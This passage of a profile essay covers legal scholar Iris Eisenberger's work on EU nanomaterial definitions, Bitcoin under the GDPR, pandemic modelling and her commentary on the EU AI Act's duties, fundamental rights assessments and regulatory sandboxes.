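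Ibo van de Poel and Zoë Robaey made a related point in the journal *NanoEthics*, where Schwarz-Plaschg, Kallhoff and Eisenberger edited a special section on the subject in 2017. They argue that designing users out of a product to make it safe is undemocratic and loses what users can contribute to safety. They want designers to ask instead who is best placed to be responsible for safety, and to design accordingly.

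Eisenberger later took a friendlier view of the concept. *Nanotechnology: Regulation and Public Discourse*, which the three editors published in 2019, includes a chapter by her and Franziska Bereuter on research that people can use for good or harm. In their view, the fundamental right to freedom of research limits what the legislature may forbid, while the rights to life and health oblige it to act. They recommend tools between law and science, such as safety by design. Her earlier and later views are compatible if parliament sets the aims and leaves only the technical means to the laboratory.

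### When is a material "nano"?

The platform also led to a study with natural scientists, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2019. Eisenberger wrote it with Martin Miernicki, who was first author, and with Hofmann, Frank von der Kammer and Antonia Praetorius. They examined whether lawyers can interpret the binding definitions of "nanomaterial" in EU law and whether laboratories can apply them.

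The statutes use the size range from the nano code in different ways. The table gives the main elements of three of them.

| EU rules on | Main elements of the definition | Share of small particles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetics | Intentionally manufactured; insoluble or biopersistent; 1 to 100 nm | Not stated |
| Novel foods | Intentionally produced; about 100 nm or less; larger clusters count if they keep properties characteristic of the nanoscale | Not stated |
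| Biocides | Natural or manufactured; particles of 1 to 100 nm | At least 50% by number |

In *Legal and practical challenges in classifying nanomaterials according to regulatory definitions*, Miernicki, Hofmann and colleagues criticise terms such as "insoluble" and "characteristic properties" as ill-defined. Nearly everything dissolves a little, so a company needs to know how much of a material can dissolve, and in which liquid, before it no longer counts as insoluble. They also criticise missing thresholds. A powder with 30% of its particles below 100 nanometres is not a nanomaterial under the biocide rules, but the cosmetics definition has no threshold, so a cosmetics company can't tell whether the same powder is one.

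Even with a threshold, someone has to count the particles, which is difficult. A powder with equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres wide just meets the 50% test, because half of its particles are small. But a particle ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, so the small ones make up only about 0.1% of the weight, and a method that mainly measures mass will barely detect them. Counting is even harder in a sun cream, where particles stick together and to other ingredients. At the 2016 workshop, the nanotechnologist Erik Reimhult had already shown that current techniques could not identify nanomaterials unambiguously by their physical properties.

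Miernicki and colleagues conclude that these problems make it nearly impossible in practice to classify materials as EU law requires. The rules may therefore fail to protect health and the environment, while companies with useful new materials face legal uncertainty. The study ends with five recommendations for more coherent and practical rules. The study's argument is stronger than Eisenberger's earlier criticism of vague terms in the nano code, because the scientists who would have to do the measuring say they can't do it.

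### Who is responsible for Bitcoin?

In November 2016 Eisenberger and Tina Ehrke-Rabel, a tax lawyer at the University of Graz, organised a workshop at BOKU on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin. Eisenberger's talk asked whether the state was eroding for the sake of technical efficiency. A second workshop followed in Graz in March 2017. That year they published a two-part article on the risks and opportunities for the state, and another on whether gambling law applies to Bitcoin miners, whose computers compete for a reward that depends largely on luck. Elisabeth Hödl, who had written the *Gattaca* article with Eisenberger in 2003, co-wrote both.

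In 2019 the three of them and Thomas Buocz, the first author, published "Bitcoin and the GDPR" in *Computer Law & Security Review*. They asked who is responsible in the Bitcoin network under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR places most duties on a "controller", the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed. A bank is the controller for its customer records, but Bitcoin has no such institution, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies of the same ledger.

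Imagine that a woman pays a clinic in bitcoin and someone later reveals which Bitcoin address is hers. Anyone can now look up the payment, and she wants it erased. There are several people she could write to, none of them ideal:

- The clinic had a purpose for the transaction, but no power over the ledger.
- The miner who added the payment chose to include it, but can't remove it now without redoing every later block, since each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before.
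- A volunteer who stores a copy can delete that copy, which leaves all the others.
- The software's developers shape the means of processing, but don't run the network.

If all of them are jointly responsible, a hobbyist with a computer at home answers for strangers' payments worldwide, but if none of them is, the woman has a right she can't use against anyone. Eisenberger's usual question, who gets to decide, helps little here because Bitcoin's designers spread power so widely that it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Buocz later also worked with her on regulatory sandboxes.

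### Graz and the pandemic

Eisenberger succeeded Stefan Storr in the chair of public law and European economic law at the University of Graz on 1 March 2020. The field covers how the state and the EU regulate business. She had applied with a lecture on whether the sharing economy could modernise this area of law. The university listed her main subjects as innovation and technology law, public economic law, and the protection of fundamental and human rights.

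She found a new example of an old problem in the pandemic. Governments closed shops and schools partly based on statistical models that predicted how many people would otherwise need intensive care. These models depend on assumptions, such as how many people each infected person meets, and a small change in them can alter the forecast a lot. Yet the resulting measures restrict the freedom of millions of people, who can hardly check the calculation.

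On 7 July 2020 Eisenberger spoke in Vienna on statistical modelling and COVID-19, covering the problems, the state's duties under fundamental rights and her demands for legal policy. A week later the Austrian Constitutional Court held that the health minister had acted unlawfully in keeping larger shops closed while smaller ones reopened, partly because the ministry's files did not show the basis for the decision. On this reasoning, a minister who relies on a model would have to put the model and its assumptions on file.

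She returned to the subject in February 2021 with an online talk at Bar-Ilan University on human rights requirements for statistical modelling. On 29 April, according to the University of Vienna list of her lectures, she gave a lecture as part of her application for the Vienna chair. It covered forecasting models and general administrative action, meaning rules that an authority issues for everyone rather than for a single case. That October she and U. Felt gave a talk on whether Austrian parliamentary debates and legal measures had portrayed the public during the pandemic as citizens able to respond or simply as objects of policy.

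## What does she do at the University of Vienna, and how does she judge the EU's AI Act?

Eisenberger took up her Vienna chair in March 2022, eleven months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and more than two years before it became law. Most of her talks since 2023 have been about AI, and she has written legal commentaries on eleven of the Act's articles.

Eisenberger gave her inaugural lecture, "Technological Erosions in Law", on 21 June 2024. A week later she received the university's teaching award together with A. Hofer and Nikolaus Forgó, a technology lawyer in her department. The private law scholar Christiane Wendehorst also works in the department.

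### Teaching and projects

The University of Vienna lists a course called "Legal Prompting" under her name in each semester from summer 2025 to summer 2026. It presumably covers how lawyers should put questions to language models. She also teaches digital law, comparative public law and human rights, and has offered a course called "The Black Mirror of Law". In summer 2025 she ran a "Legal Design Sprint", in which students looked for interdisciplinary solutions to legal problems.

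Judging by its title, her largest current project is probably "Mutual Assistance in the Digital Age", which runs from January 2026 to December 2027. In public law, mutual assistance usually means that one authority helps another, for example by sharing information from its files. The University of Vienna also lists her as leader of a project that uses weather data to predict mould toxins in grain, a subject that would have suited her old institute at BOKU.

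Between 2020 and 2023 she gave several talks for Responsible Robotics, a Munich project on AI in healthcare work, including one with S. Scholz and Sophia Witz in January 2023. She also belongs to a working group on AI and human rights with Reinhard Klaushofer, a public lawyer in Salzburg. She spoke at the group's conference there in November 2023 about what human rights require of AI in a pluralistic society.

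### Eleven articles of the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits.

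If a city buys software that assesses who is entitled to housing benefit, the software company is the provider, the city is the deployer, and the system is high-risk because of its use. The table shows what the articles Eisenberger comments on would mean for them and for companies still testing a system.

| Articles | Who has to act | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | Provider | Run a quality management system, keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, correct faults, cooperate with authorities |
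| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, tell the people affected |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| 59 | Sandbox participants | Conditions for reusing personal data to develop AI in the public interest |
| 60 | Providers testing outside a sandbox | Conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world |
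| 62 | Member states and the EU's AI Office | Support for small companies, such as priority access to sandboxes |

She wrote on Articles 16 to 21, 26 and 27 for a German commentary that Wendehorst edits with Mario Martini. Lawyers and courts use such commentaries to interpret provisions, so their authors have some influence on how officials apply a new law. According to the University of Vienna's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger*, she wrote these sections alone for the first edition in 2024 and with Thomas Sebastian Zhegu-Binder for the second in 2026, when Witz also contributed to Article 27. The part on Articles 26 and 27 grew from 29 pages to 54. She and Zhegu-Binder, then publishing as Thomas Sebastian Binder, also covered Articles 59, 60 and 62 in an English commentary that Forgó edited with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Peggy Valcke.

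Most of the duties in the table don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 16 to 21, 26 and 27, along with the other main rules on high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. If the city's software is in use before December 2027, the company and the city have until August 2030 to comply.

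The amendments changed the content of the duties much less. Providers must still have a quality management system, but smaller ones may run a simpler version. Articles 59 and 62 did not change.

### Who checks the effects on fundamental rights?

Article 27 is the part of the Act closest to Eisenberger's work on fundamental rights. Before the city starts using the software, it has to describe how and how often it will do so, who will be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also has to explain how staff will supervise the system, what they will do if something goes wrong and how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Private companies have the same duty if they provide public services, or if they use AI to check people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

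The deployer therefore assesses its own plans. In *Regulating AI*, a guest article for the university's magazine, Eisenberger (2024) criticises the Act for leaving the protection of fundamental rights mainly to industry and to the administrative bodies that use AI. She doesn't mention Article 27 there, but the criticism fits it well. The city wants the software because it saves staff time, and the city also has to judge whether that saving is worth the risk to applicants.

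The assessment does little for people whose applications the city rejects. They have no right to take part in it, and they can't have a court strike it down because it was done carelessly. But they can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the city to explain the AI's role in its decision. Eisenberger considers these rights, which legislators added late in the negotiations, only marginally related to the traditional protection of fundamental rights.

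Even without the AI Act, the applicant can challenge the refusal before an administrative court in Austria, and data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. But she sees only her own case, so she may not know that the software treats people from her district worse than others. An assessment before first use is supposed to find such patterns, so it matters who carries it out and who reads it.

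The 2026 amendments make the assessment easier. The city may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, which avoids duplicate work where the two assessments overlap. The AI Office must also supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. But officials might treat the questionnaire as just a form to fill in, and an assessment of how the city handles data might not cover whether its decisions are fair.

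### Testing a skin cancer detector

Eisenberger's most detailed academic work on the Act is about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines.

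Sebastian Pfotenhauer, a scholar of science and technology studies at the Technical University of Munich, had worked with Eisenberger on the subject before. In September 2019 they gave a talk in New Orleans, "Living in the Laboratory", about how people can opt in or out when their surroundings become a test site. According to the University of Vienna's *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023), their later paper with Buocz builds on the EU research project SCALINGS and is part of Buocz's dissertation on human responsibility for robots, AI systems and distributed networks.

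Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger (2023), in *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*, ask how useful the sandboxes in the draft Act would be for testing an AI system that detects skin cancer. This is a good test case because such a system could save lives by recognising melanomas early, but could also delay treatment until it no longer works by wrongly classifying a melanoma as harmless. They see considerable potential in sandboxes, but raise five legal objections. They were writing about a draft, so each objection is worth checking against the current law.

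They argue that the draft blurred the boundary between the EU's powers and those of the member states. National authorities would set up and run the sandboxes within an EU legal framework, while health care is largely a national responsibility. The final Act obliges every member state to set up a sandbox or share one with others, under common rules from the European Commission. In its December 2025 draft of these rules, the Commission aims for uniform interpretation and for countries to recognise each other's results. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. The division of powers is therefore clearer than in 2021, but more authorities are involved. ZEVEDI (2026), a research centre in Hesse, describes a German pilot project in which the federal network regulator, the federal data protection commissioner and a Hessian ministry tested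 how a sandbox could work. A sandbox for a cancer detector would probably need the medical device authority as well.

The objection about legality resembles Lachmayer's criticism of Austria's rules for self-driving cars. An authority needs a definite legal basis for what it permits, and the draft left most of the conditions to later Commission rules. The final Act is more precise. The company and the authority have to agree on a plan, and the authority may not waive the law for participants but can only use the discretion that existing law gives it. This largely answers the objection, but it also makes sandboxes less useful to companies. Ahern points out that companies get no relaxation of the rules and, when they leave, no presumption that their product complies with the Act.

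Equal treatment is a problem because a participant gets free advice from the regulator while its competitor has to pay a lawyer. Under the Act, authorities must now provide "broad and equal access" and are expected to keep up with demand, although small companies and start-ups have priority. In practice, access has depended mostly on the country. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, it was still the only one operating in the EU in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline for the others from August 2026 to August 2027. Spain has reduced the inequality a little by publishing guidelines that are based on what its authority learned and that non-participants can also use.

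Legislators have only partly dealt with the liability risk for innovators. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for damage to others. If the detector misses a melanoma, the company can't use the regulator's supervision as a defence. This liability may deter a start-up, though it would be odd to make the patient bear the loss instead.

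The last objection, that the draft did not require test participants' informed consent, is the most serious for patients. Legislators addressed it mainly for tests outside sandboxes. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes (2026), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, treat sandboxes and real-world testing as two tools for experiments. Article 61 requires participants' free and informed consent for real-world tests under Article 60, with an exception for some police uses. For tests inside a sandbox, the Act only obliges the authority and the company to agree on suitable safeguards. The 2026 amendments narrow this gap by requiring the sandbox plan to incorporate any real-world testing plan, though it would have been simpler to apply the consent rule in both cases.

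### Borrowing from clinical investigations

Buocz and colleagues propose a more targeted legal basis, inspired by established test procedures such as clinical investigations of medical devices. Under EU device law, a company must have a plan setting out the purpose and risks before it tests a new device on patients. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and for riskier devices the authority must also approve it. Patients must consent and can leave at any time, and insurance or a similar arrangement must be in place in case they are harmed.

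Such a model would address several of the objections, because the law would state what the authority must examine, every applicant would face the same conditions, and insurance would protect both the patient and a small company. It would also make sandboxes more like the medical trials from which Walport got the idea.

Article 60 now works in a similar way. A provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, may test for six months with one possible extension, and must let people withdraw without giving a reason. The Council of the EU had already included such rules in its negotiating position of December 2022, so the similarity doesn't show that legislators followed the paper. Article 60 is also weaker because it doesn't create its own ethics review, and because a plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law rules this out.

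Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III, so it did not apply to the skin cancer detector. The European Union then extended it to products such as medical devices, without replacing the existing rules on testing them. The company therefore still has to follow the rules on clinical investigations where they apply, and its patients already have the protection that the paper proposes for sandboxes. The proposal may matter more for systems with no tradition of such rules, such as software that selects job applicants. There are no ethics committees for that software, and it is harder to say what "withdrawing" would mean for someone who needs the job.

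### Too much and too little

On 3 June 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Eisenberger spoke at the Austrian jurists' conference, a large meeting of the legal profession, about the challenges that the use of AI poses for fundamental rights. The lecture came out in 2024 as a 15-page text. In November 2023 she gave a talk in Paris called "Large Language Models: Experimenting with Democracy", and the University of Vienna lists a keynote in Aarhus that December titled "EU AI Act: Overreach, Underreach, No Reach".

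Eisenberger gave the fullest public statement of her view in a guest article that appeared in the newspaper *Der Standard* on 18 April 2024 and in English a week later. She begins by asking why a sausage stand in Vienna has to meet more requirements than a socio-technological experiment worth billions. She writes that companies could put a language model on the market without any outside quality check, even if millions of people were using it within weeks, and that anyone who found this problematic was quickly called technophobic.

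Data protection, copyright and competition law already applied to AI, and Eisenberger finds the reluctance to use them "fascinating". This matters to her argument because a new law will not help much if authorities hesitate to enforce the ones they have.

Eisenberger describes the Act as product safety law, with stricter rules for riskier systems. The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based only on their citizenship or address. It allows a care robot in a retirement home, but under strict requirements that protect residents' privacy and dignity. Fred, the Austrian finance ministry's chatbot, has to make clear that it is an AI.

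She thinks the criticism of the Act is justified, and writes that it "regulates too much and too little at the same time". In her view, companies have to carry out expensive and difficult tasks under a text of more than 450 pages, with imprecise language and many political compromises. Yet the Act gives everyone else too little protection, or none, against dangers such as AI weapons and the effects of AI on the climate. Individuals can hardly enforce it, and it doesn't provide for citizens to participate. She had treated democratisation as one of the aims of technology law in her habilitation, so the lack of participation must particularly disappoint her.

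Even so, she argues that the Act is much better than its reputation. She fears a world in which AI sorts people into classes and turns them from holders of fundamental rights into objects that technology controls. Her worry about algorithms goes back at least to her 2011 article on personalised websites. She says anyone who wants to live in a liberal democracy in five years has to accept that democracy and the rule of law cost money and take time.

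This defence is a better argument for regulating AI than for this particular Act. A critic could share her fear and still think that a shorter law with rights people can enforce would do more to prevent what she fears. Her own criticism lends some support to that view. The best reply is probably that the choice in 2024 was between this Act and none, and that amending a flawed law is easier than passing a new one. The July 2026 amendments only partly support this reply. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but they gave individuals no general right to enforce the Act and postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

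The sausage stand comparison has also become slightly less apt since August 2025, when providers of general-purpose models first had to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. But providers do most of this themselves, and no authority has to approve a model before its release. Ahern notes that the Act doesn't rely on public authorities to authorise high-risk systems either. Experts still disagree about how to test a language model, whereas an inspector knows what to measure in a sausage. A defender of the Act's approach could cite this difference, but it is a reason to design any check carefully and hardly a reason to trust the models more.

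In 2025 Eisenberger spoke on general-purpose models in Taiwan and on AI in public administration at a conference of Austria's pension insurance institution. NUS Law's *Technological Innovation* (2026) reports on a seminar she gave in Singapore on 13 February 2026. She described the AI Act as part of an emerging EU "digital constitution", together with the GDPR and the laws on online platforms. She said that the AI Act translates fundamental rights into technical standards for products, whereas the GDPR starts from people's rights. She also pointed out that setting these standards is complicated and that national authorities differ in how well they can enforce the law.

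At the end of the seminar, she questioned whether such a comprehensive and technical model can balance innovation, the single market and the protection of rights. She compared it with the approach in Singapore, which regulates AI step by step and relies on sandboxes.
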